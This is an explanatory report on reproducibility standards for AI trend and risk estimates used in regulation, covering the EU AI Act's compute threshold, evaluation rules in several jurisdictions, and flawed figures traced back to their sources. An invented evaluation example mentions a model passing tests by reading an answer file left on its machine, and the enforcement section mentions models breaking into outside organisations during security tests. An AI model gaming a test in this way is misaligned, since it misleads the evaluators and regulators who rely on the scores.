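# Reproducibility standards for AI trend and risk estimates used in policy

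## The estimates that reach AI policy and what it means to check them

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence rely on numbers such as the amount of computation that went into a model, the rate at which models are improving, a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, and the date by which experts expect some milestone. A policy estimate is a number like these that officials use to justify, set or apply a rule. Reproducibility standards are requirements that let someone other than the author check the number. They include publishing data and code, re-analysing the data, repeating a test, and registering a forecast before the outcome is known. Many of them come from economics, psychology and medicine, where researchers adopted them after many published results failed when rechecked.

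The EU's AI Act uses one such number, a model's training compute, to help decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, and training compute is the total number of these steps over all of a model's training. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists these powers, which include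 fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and requests to withdraw or recall a model.

Legislators chose the 10^25 threshold for training compute rather than measuring it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers only a likely reason for the choice, which is that the figure would catch models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. So there is no obvious calculation to re-run, but the threshold serves its purpose only if several factual claims are true, and people can check those.

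For a compute threshold to work, regulators must be able to tell which side of it a model falls on, and more compute must mean more capability. The first condition is met fairly well, since the two usual ways of counting training compute mostly agree to within a factor of two. On the second, Erben and colleagues report a strong link between compute and how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, a weak link between compute and performance averaged over many tasks, and no reliable link for any single task. Extra training after the main run makes capability even harder to infer from compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would.

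Capability also has to track risk, a relationship that Erben and colleagues call "poorly understood". Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would rely mostly on other evidence to choose safeguards.

Where to set the threshold is partly a question of fact and partly one of staffing. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, arguing that the present figure covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed a revision. The European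 Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. It must amend the threshold when the state of the art makes that necessary. The figure is 10^25 on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026.

### Five kinds of estimate

The quarrel over the threshold already draws on several sorts of number, and they go wrong in different ways.

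Resource trends describe the chips, money, electricity and compute that go into AI. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a regulator who reviews the rule's threshold every six months has to allow for a doubling between reviews. The weakness of these trends is usually in the underlying data. Few developers report their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate much of it.

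Capability trends describe how well models perform. The same study charts 231 language models by how well they predict text, and the models with larger training runs do better. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because steady progress in predicting text need not mean steady progress in anything that concerns legislators.

Test results on a single model are narrower, but they can matter more to the company concerned. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Article 51 names benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a model has high impact capabilities. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, a paper on AI governance, cite one such result, in which language models scored 24% when researchers asked them to replicate leading machine-learning papers. The paper gives the figure without stating the model's name, tools or budget. All three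 affect the score, so a regulator could do very little with the figure alone.

Forecasts and expert surveys concern future events. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, a gap wide enough that a regulator might need a far larger staff at the high end than at the low end. All three dates have now passed, so anyone with a good list of models can score the forecast.

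Estimates of social or economic effects are the least like laboratory measurements. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite on the disruption of job markets, is an early attempt to estimate how language models could affect work. Such an estimate is hard to test even afterwards, because employment also depends on interest rates, trade and many other factors.

### Four checks on one number

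"Checking" a number can mean at least four things. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out the first three definitions below, which follow SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large American programme that tested published social science.

| Check | Data | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
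| Reproduction | The same | The same | Does the published result come out again? |
| Robustness check | The same | Other reasonable analyses | Does the conclusion survive? |
| Replication | Newly collected | A test of the same claim | Does the claim hold beyond the original data? |
| Validity | Whatever bears on the meaning of the measure | Comparison with the thing itself | Does the measure capture what its users take it to capture, inside the test and outside it? |

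An invented case shows how far apart the answers can be. A government institute tests a model on 200 short programs, each with one security flaw that the model gets three tries to find. It finds 120 of the flaws, or 60%. A draft rule requires a security review before release for any model that scores above 50%, so this model appears to need one.

Reproducing the result is the easy part of checking it. An outsider runs the institute's scoring script on the stored answers and gets 120 out of 200, which shows that the institute reported its result accurately.

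In a robustness check, analysts keep the stored answers but change the choices made in scoring them. One analyst might consider three tries too generous and count only the first, in which case the model succeeds on 96 exercises, or 48%. Another might allow all three tries but remove 40 exercises whose solutions were on the web before the model's training. The model had solved 36 of those, which leaves 84 successes out of 160, or 52.5%. Both choices are defensible, but only the second keeps the model above the threshold.

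A replication needs new data. The institute writes 200 new exercises to the same specification and again allows three tries. The model solves 98 of them, or 49%. Luck in the draw of exercises is a poor explanation for the drop, because if the model were equally good at both sets, a gap of eleven points or more would occur about three times in a hundred. The most obvious possible explanation is the solutions on the web.

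Even after these checks, the scores may not be a valid measure of how well the model would do in a real attack. Someone reading the logs might find that the model passed some exercises by reading an answer file left on the machine. Real attackers also face defenders who respond, and programs that are thousands of times longer and may not contain a flaw, so a model could do well on the exercises and badly in a real attack. It could also do better in a real attack than in the test if the attacker gives it tools that the institute did not. To find out, someone has to compare the scores with performance on realistic targets, since re-running the script does not test this.

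Every outsider who re-ran the analysis would get the same 60%, even if the script contained a mistake such as counting blank answers as successes. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a press release on one of the SCORE studies, states that successful reproduction confirms precise reporting but does not establish whether the theory is sound, the measure valid or the finding replicable. A failed reproduction does not prove that the original analysis was wrong either, since the documentation may be incomplete or the person re-running the analysis may have made a mistake. SCORE researchers also found only weak relations among their measures of credibility, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), so one check does not predict another very well.

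For example, anyone can estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by applying a simple formula to two published figures, the model's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on. This estimate is reproducible and puts the model above the EU's compute threshold, but it does not establish whether the model is dangerous.

### Two meanings of "reproducibility"

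The table follows one of several usages of "reproducibility". The SCORE paper, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), defines it as getting the same results from the same analysis of the same data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call a finding reproducible when an independent group reaches it with its own materials and a changed method or dataset ("different team, different experimental setup"). They call it replicable when the group keeps the original setup but still builds its own materials. An outsider who runs the author's script on the author's data therefore meets the SCORE paper's definition but neither of the other two.

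The confusion over these terms is old. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, once used the definitions they adopt but later changed its own. The Center for Open Science calls the vocabulary "kind of a mess" and concedes that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

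Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite an audit of an economics journal's data archive alongside projects in psychology and cancer biology that repeated experiments. In SCORE's terms, the audit concerned reproduction and the projects attempted replication. A failed reproduction may mean only that files are missing or code is broken, while a failed replication casts some doubt on the claim itself. Counting both kinds of failure under one term makes it hard to tell what went wrong or what a government should require to prevent it.

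A law that asked for "reproducible" evidence without defining the word would allow two readings. A company that read it as Miske and colleagues do could publish its logs and scoring script and consider the requirement met. A regulator who read it the other way would expect an independent team to build its own test and reach the same finding, which could take months and might require access that only the company can grant. The 60% in the invented case meets the company's standard but may well fail the regulator's. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines the word for its own purposes, but a rule without a definition leaves the dispute to be settled during enforcement.

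### Weak standards and regulatory capture

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mainly argue that weak research standards take away policymakers' ability to make good rules. Terminology is a small part of their argument.

Between 2019 and 2024, yearly publications in information and computer science rose by 72%, from about 476,000 to about 819,000, while no other field in the paper's comparison grew by more than about 34%. AI venues do not require authors to register experiments in advance, many have no guidance on sample sizes, and negative results seldom appear. The paper therefore predicts that unreliable findings will pile up faster than anyone can sort them. It calls the balance between sound and unsound papers the signal-to-noise ratio. When this ratio is low, officials struggle to tell which risks deserve priority, and companies can exploit the confusion because they know more than their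 regulators do. The paper warns that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Policymakers then keep the cycle going by failing to demand better research. The paper proposes preregistration (a dated public record of the plan before the results exist), larger samples with proper statistics, and publication of negative results.

It is a position paper, written for a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and is best read as one. The authors call their figures "entirely indicative". Their publication counts cover all of computer science, they placed each field on a scale of reproducibility largely by their own reading of earlier studies, and they gauged code sharing at a leading conference by whether papers mention GitHub, a website where programmers post code. They do not measure what share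 of AI findings fail, and they document no AI rule that went wrong because of a failed finding. Much of their argument relies on analogy with other sciences.

A noisy literature is also weaker evidence that regulators are misled than it seems, because officials do not choose papers at random. In Erben and colleagues' study, the growth rate of training compute, the chart of 231 models and the forecast of models over the threshold all rely on data from one research group, Epoch AI. An error in that data would matter more to the European debate than thousands of weak conference papers that no official reads.

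The claim that companies have an information advantage has firmer support. Erben and colleagues write that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute, so they based much of their guidance to the Commission on limited data and informal discussion with employees of AI companies. They also warn that if regulators tied the threshold to the largest known training runs, leading laboratories could move it by choosing what to disclose and when.

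## Identifying the requirements that already apply

Of the rules in force, the EU's cover the quality of a developer's tests in the most detail. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, details this duty in its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Other companies must demonstrate compliance another way.

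### The European standard for model evaluations

Signatories promise evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test, and external validity means that it is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. Under this definition, which is close to the one Miske and colleagues use, an independent team does not have to build its own test.

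The Code gives examples of how a company may show reproducibility:

- a successful peer review, or a reproduction by an independent third party
- secure release to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, of adequate amounts of the evaluation data and code, with documentation of the methods, the computing environment and the elicitation (the work of getting the model's best performance)
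- use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools

The examples are joined by "and/or", but they are far from equal as evidence that a result can be reproduced. An independent reproduction shows that someone else got the same result. A peer reviewer may never run the code, and a public tool makes it easier to repeat the work but doesn't show that anyone has tried.

A company that ran the invented test from the previous section, with its 200 flawed programs, could meet the reproducibility requirement by giving the AI Office its script, stored answers and settings. The Code's examples for internal validity would catch more problems, because they include keeping test data out of training, re-running the test under changed conditions and inspecting transcripts in detail. These steps could expose both the solutions on the web and the answer file left on the machine. The examples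 for external validity are weaker. A company may document how its test differs from the real world, but a regulator cannot tell from a list of differences how much they change the score. None of the examples includes testing on a newly written set of exercises, the check that lowered the invented score to 49%.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with all relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test. It must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Five random samples can easily miss a problem. If the model had solved 20 of the 200 exercises by reading the answer file, five random transcripts would include at least one of those cases only about 41% of the time, compared with about 97% for thirty transcripts. The AI Office may ask for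 a larger sample.

Outsiders see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In most cases, then, the people able to re-run a test are the AI Office and any evaluators that it or the company brings in. Signatories must normally engage independent external evaluators, but they may go without if a search finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The quick automated tests that companies run during development do not have to meet the standard, even though their results help decide when a fuller assessment takes place.

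### A proposed taskforce to maintain the standard

Much of the standard matches earlier proposals in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for the research organisation RAND. Its definition of reproducibility is almost the same. The paper cites evidence that tests fall short of that definition even when the questions stay the same, such as a science benchmark whose results were noisy across ten runs. Its example of weak external validity is Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not allow for users cheaply removing its safeguards through further training.

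The paper's fourth requirement, portability, is missing from the Code's standard. A test is portable if different institutions can easily run it on their own machines. Without this requirement, a company could hand over complete code that works only on its internal systems, and the AI Office might need weeks of engineering before it could check anything. The paper also recommends specifying sample sizes, random seeds and statistical power. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" without giving a number.

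One reason to leave some of this open is Paskov and colleagues' warning that rigid standards could do harm in a field where methods change quickly and benchmark questions leak into training data. They therefore proposed a taskforce of independent researchers, within either the AI Act's Scientific Panel or its Advisory Forum, to keep the standards up to date. Both bodies now exist. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 experts and its subjects include evaluation methodologies. The panel could do much of the taskforce's proposed job, though advising on methods is a looser task than maintaining a published standard that companies must meet.

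### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. Within weeks, the Office used one of those powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. More than 30 companies had received requests by 1 September, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

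The most prominent cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations during security tests in the summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the subjects of the requests included external evaluation, security and the monitoring of how people use models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

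Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The answer may affect evidence as well as security, since companies run many of their evaluations before they put a model on the market.

The 3% ceiling on fines rises to €15 million where that is larger, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). No public decision yet shows how the AI Office would treat a test result that it could not reproduce. The Office may also struggle to attempt many reproductions, since its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In November several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend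 on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### American rules for federal agencies

In the United States, the Information Quality Act, a provision in a December 2000 spending law, required the White House's Office of Management and Budget to write quality guidelines for information that federal agencies publish. The guidelines, issued in 2002, apply a reproducibility test to "influential" scientific, financial and statistical information, meaning information with a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions.

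Such information must be "capable of being substantially reproduced", subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision. For an analytic result, this means that independently analyzing the same data with identical methods would give a similar answer. Agencies should generally disclose enough about the data and methods for a qualified member of the public to attempt that analysis. They may tolerate less imprecision in more important information.

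The Commerce Department could, for example, justify a reporting rule by stating that training compute grows fivefold a year. If it presented a private research group's estimate as its own view, the guidelines would still apply. The department would need to let outsiders see the list of models, the compute figure for each and the method of fitting the trend. An outsider could then recover the fivefold rate, but would not learn from this whether the figures for individual models were right. The guidelines separately require agencies to present accurate, reliable and unbiased information, but this is harder to check by re-running a calculation.

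The exceptions are broad. The guidelines don't cover press releases or court filings, and agencies decide which kinds of original data they can practicably subject to the test, given ethical limits, cost and confidentiality. When privacy or trade secrets prevent publication of the data behind an analysis, the agency must instead apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and disclose which checks it made. This exception could easily become the norm in AI policy because companies hold so much of the data.

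Anyone affected by the information can ask the agency to correct it and, if the agency refuses, can appeal to the same agency. Outside review is scarce. The Salt Institute, an industry group, sued for the data behind a government-funded trial on salt and blood pressure. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the Act gives outsiders no legal right to the information or to its correctness.

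President Trump added to these duties in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lists nine qualities of good science, starting with "reproducible", but does not specify which kind of check that word means. Agencies must publish the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information that they produce or use, unless the law or concerns such as national security and confidential business information prevent it. Unlike the 2002 guidelines, the order covers information that an agency uses as well as information that it publishes.

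The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health published implementation plans that August, covering practices such as data sharing, peer review and support for replication studies. However, these plans are only weak evidence that practice has changed, and an early dispute damaged the order's reputation. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a climate assessment by five authors whom its secretary had selected, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. More than 85 climate scientists then responded with a long critique, arguing that the assessment misrepresented the literature.

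Critics object more to who applies the nine qualities than to the qualities themselves, many of which scientists have promoted for years. The order makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, with power to correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter, organised by Stand Up for Science, warning that political appointees could use the standard to reject inconvenient findings. Some also feared a repeat of the agency's 2021 data-access rule, which would have given less weight to health studies with confidential data. The order creates no right that outsiders can enforce in court, so it gives little recourse to a researcher who thinks an appointee has applied it selectively.

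### Britain's Aqua Book

The British rules were a response to an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had beaten the existing operator, Virgin Trains, to the contract to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Each bidder had to offer a loan guarantee in case its forecasts of passenger revenue were too optimistic. Officials calculated the size of the guarantees by adapting a tool built for a different purpose, and they treated its inflation-adjusted figures as cash amounts. They also did not follow the procedure they had described to bidders.

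The department had not given the bidders the tool, so they could not re-run the calculation. The errors emerged while officials were preparing to defend the award against a legal challenge from Virgin. In October the department cancelled the competition and expected to repay bidders about £40 million in costs. Re-running the spreadsheet would have returned the same wrong figure, so finding the errors required someone to ask what the tool was for and what units it used.

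A review by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, found more than 500 "business-critical" models in use across government. The review led to the Aqua Book, which the Treasury published as guidance in 2015. Under this guidance, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective. Its uncertainty should be understood and managed, and its results should answer the original question robustly. "Repeatable" means that the same inputs and constraints produce the same outputs. Analysts must also verify that the model calculates correctly and validate that it suits the decision at hand.

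The amount of checking increases with the stakes, from tests by the model's developer to an external audit. The book also requires the person who commissions an analysis to explain what decision it will serve, the analyst to document it, and somebody else to assure its quality. This guidance would cover a British forecast of how many AI models will cross a compute threshold if officials used the forecast to plan a regulator's staffing.

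The Aqua Book applies to central government and the bodies attached to it. It is guidance, so breaking it carries no fine, and companies and members of the public have no dedicated way to demand a correction. Pressure to follow it comes from senior officials' accountability for their departments' models, from auditors and Parliament, and occasionally from legal challenges by losing bidders.

### California and New York

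California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They must send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency-services office.

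The law requires disclosure but sets no standard for the tests. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that reported its 60% score in the invented test would probably be telling the truth, even if many of the solutions were on the web. A court would have to decide whether leaving out that detail made the summary misleading.

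The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that modelled it largely on California's law, which has no such requirement. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

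### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must comply | Estimates covered | Evidence required | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Full evaluations of their models | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Information requests, evaluation by the AI Office and fines under the AI Act |
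| Information Quality Act guidelines | US federal agencies | Influential information they publish | Enough data and method for a similar result, or rigorous robustness checks if data are confidential | Correction request and appeal, both decided by the agency |
| "Gold standard science" order | US federal agencies | Influential scientific information they produce or use | Public data, models and code, with exceptions | Internal correction and possible staff discipline |
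| Aqua Book | UK central government | Analysis that supports decisions | Repeatable analysis and quality assurance in proportion to the stakes | Scrutiny by senior officials, auditors and Parliament |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Catastrophic-risk assessments | Published summaries and disclosure of third-party involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic-risk assessments | Largely the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

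For the most part, the EU demands better evidence from companies than from itself. A signatory's dangerous-capability test must be reproducible, and a company that fails its duties under the AI Act risks a large fine. The Act sets no matching standard for the growth rates and model counts that inform a change to the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission could adopt Erben and colleagues' growth rate for training compute before anyone has reproduced it.

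By contrast, US federal and British officials have written duties that cover their own trend estimates, while US federal guidance for AI evaluators, such as NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. The EU and the two American states can fine a company, but an official who publishes an irreproducible trend mostly answers to colleagues and superiors.

None of the six rules applies to a parliament or state legislature, so none requires the lawmakers who set the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds to show their calculations.

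Forecasts face the lightest requirements, even when companies make them. The EU Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, and to justify the estimate, stating its assumptions and uncertainties. It also lists forecasts of compute use and algorithmic efficiency as ways to gather background information. Neither kind of forecast has to meet the standard for model evaluations. A company could forecast in January that its models were three years from a dangerous level, reach that level in June, and still have met the Code's requirement for the forecast if it had justified it. The Code tells companies to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set safety margins, but it does not require them to publish accuracy scores for their earlier forecasts.

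## Tracing a figure back to its data

Officials usually see a figure as one sentence in a briefing, without the data and sometimes without the name of the study. The first check is to trace the figure from the policy document to the study, and then to the table and the data. The official records what the researchers measured, what they measured it on, when they did so, and how uncertain the result is. This takes little statistical skill, and only the last step, reaching the data, may require the researchers' cooperation.

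### Five questions in order

1. Where did the number first appear? The official follows citations until they reach a document that reports its own data or calculation. Finding one rules out a number with no source, and comparing the wording exposes changes made in the retelling. It also shows when two documents that seem to confirm each other share one origin, as many papers on AI trends do when they draw on Epoch AI.
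2. What did the authors count, and out of what total? The answer rules out a quotation that describes a different quantity from the one in the table.
3. Which cases does the figure cover, and from what dates? This rules out applying it to models, companies or years that the authors never studied.
4. Who has seen the data? If somebody independent has examined the records, or the organisations that supplied them confirm that they did, outright invention becomes very unlikely. None of the other questions can establish this.
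5. Which inputs did the authors measure, which did they assume, and how large an error do they allow for? The answer rules out mistaking a rough guess for a measurement.

A figure should not be the only support for a rule if its source can't be found or no independent person has seen its data. Officials can often fix the other problems by quoting the figure again with its conditions restored.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams quote a 24% score for replicating machine-learning papers but do not name the model. The score matches a result in *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built on 20 conference papers. *PaperBench* splits each replication into many small graded tasks, and 24% is the average share of the available credit that the model earned, not the share of papers it replicated. The model was OpenAI's o1, in a setup that stopped it from finishing early, and in the standard setup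 it scored about 13%. Recording these details would discourage writers from presenting 24% as a fact about language models in general, or about models released since.

### A percentage of the wrong total

Some figures prove unreliable as soon as someone looks for the total behind them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, came from groups that use AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity centre and two at Safe Security, a security company.

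The claim grew stronger as it was repeated, starting within the paper. The body attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the executive summary says AI drove 80% of attacks. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, and TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* both described the attacks as "powered" by AI. An attack by a group that uses AI is not necessarily driven by AI. If a gang once used a chatbot to edit an email, the paper's method would count every attack it made that year toward the 80%.

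The paper's tables show that 80.83% is eight named groups' share of the attacks made by ten groups in 2024. The eight groups made 2,272 attacks that year. The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events in 2023 and 2024, but this number equals the 2024 attacks of those eight groups plus two others, Play and Medusa. The paper's heading for the table of these ten groups describes them all as "AI-associated", and the total leaves out every other ransomware group.

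The evidence that the eight groups used AI is also thin. For four of them, the reference is an advisory from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Those four account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. A critic quoted in *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* objected that CISA had never mentioned AI in such reports. For Akira, which made another 314 attacks, the reference is a web page whose title is a warning about AI-driven attacks to come in 2025, so it cannot show that the group used AI in 2024.

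Finding any of this required no private data, yet the paper stayed up for almost seven months. When security researchers eventually read it closely, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "almost complete nonsense", and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). By 3 November 2025, MIT Sloan had removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. If a way to measure it still had to be found, it is hard to see how the paper could give a percentage to two decimal places.

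A similar figure appears in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The headline refers to attacks, but the first sentence refers to 84% of surveyed victims. The two percentages could differ a good deal if some victims suffered several attacks. The source is Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, a security company's survey of IT and security professionals. Its summary states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and that 44% of ransomware victims had their own AI systems exploited. An official would need the questionnaire to learn how these figures fit together and what "in some way" covers. It would also help to know how respondents could tell that an attacker had used AI, since a well-written phishing email doesn't show whether AI wrote it.

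### Data that nobody independent had seen

The ransomware paper at least showed its counts. In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a paper about an AI tool used at an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper reported that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations (The Decoder, 2025). According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it.

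It reached public institutions within months. The references to it listed in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* include a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. Lagarde gave the speech, *The transformative power of AI*, on 1 April 2025. The briefing, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, is dated 27 March 2025 and summarised three studies.

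By then MIT already had doubts. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had raised questions with Acemoglu and Autor in January. The two economists took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. On the same day the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing, which now covered two studies; the missing one was presumably the student's.

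The public warning came about six months after the paper appeared. The briefing and the speech both fell in the weeks when the review was under way but secret, so a careful official searching for published criticism would have found little cause for concern. The paper also defined its numbers clearly and gave a plausible account of how the company had introduced the tool. The only reason to hold back was uncertainty about who had seen the data, because the company was anonymous and nobody there had publicly confirmed the study. That is weak evidence of misconduct, since economists often promise companies anonymity, but it was a good reason to include a caution when presenting the paper to legislators as one of three case studies. MIT has never explained publicly what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law.

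A faster and more consequential case came from medicine. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients. The study used records that a small American company, Surgisphere, said it had collected from 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the death rate appeared to be about a third higher among those given hydroxychloroquine alone than among those given neither drug. Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors, and the other three had not seen the raw records.

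Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial. French and British regulators also had trials suspend recruitment. No hospital had publicly confirmed supplying data, and neither the journal nor its reviewers had examined the database.

Outsiders found the fault by comparing the paper with public records. It reported 73 deaths at five Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the official count for all of Australia was 67. Surgisphere said the error came from assigning a hospital to the wrong continent. On 28 May more than a hundred researchers published an open letter asking for the data and the names of the hospitals. The other three authors then commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements. The three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days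 after publication. The World Health Organization had decided on 3 June to resume its trial.

The subject probably explains much of the speed. Thousands of specialists had an urgent reason to read the paper, and outsiders can count deaths by country. The MIT student's paper was about one anonymous laboratory, so there was no official total to compare it with.

A bad source does not prove a claim false. On 5 June, RECOVERY, a large randomised British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. That trial, rather than the bad source, gave doctors good reason to stop prescribing the drug to those patients.

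### An estimate that lost its conditions

A figure can also mislead even when it comes from a genuine study with published calculations. In June 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their largest figure was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. *MIT Technology Review* ran the headline "Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes".

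The table behind the headline has a separate line for a single training run. Training the large version of the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, produced an estimated 192 pounds, or 0.15% of a car's lifetime emissions. The 626,155-pound figure was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Developers rarely do this, and others can use the resulting design without repeating the search. The headline therefore overstated the study's own figure for one training run by a factor of about 3,260. The mistake was easy to make because the table listed the search under the heading "Training one model".

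Google researchers had carried out the search, and their paper reported its length but not its electricity use. Strubell and colleagues had to estimate the rest:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search length, in full training runs | 979 million steps ÷ 300,000 steps per run | 3,263 runs |
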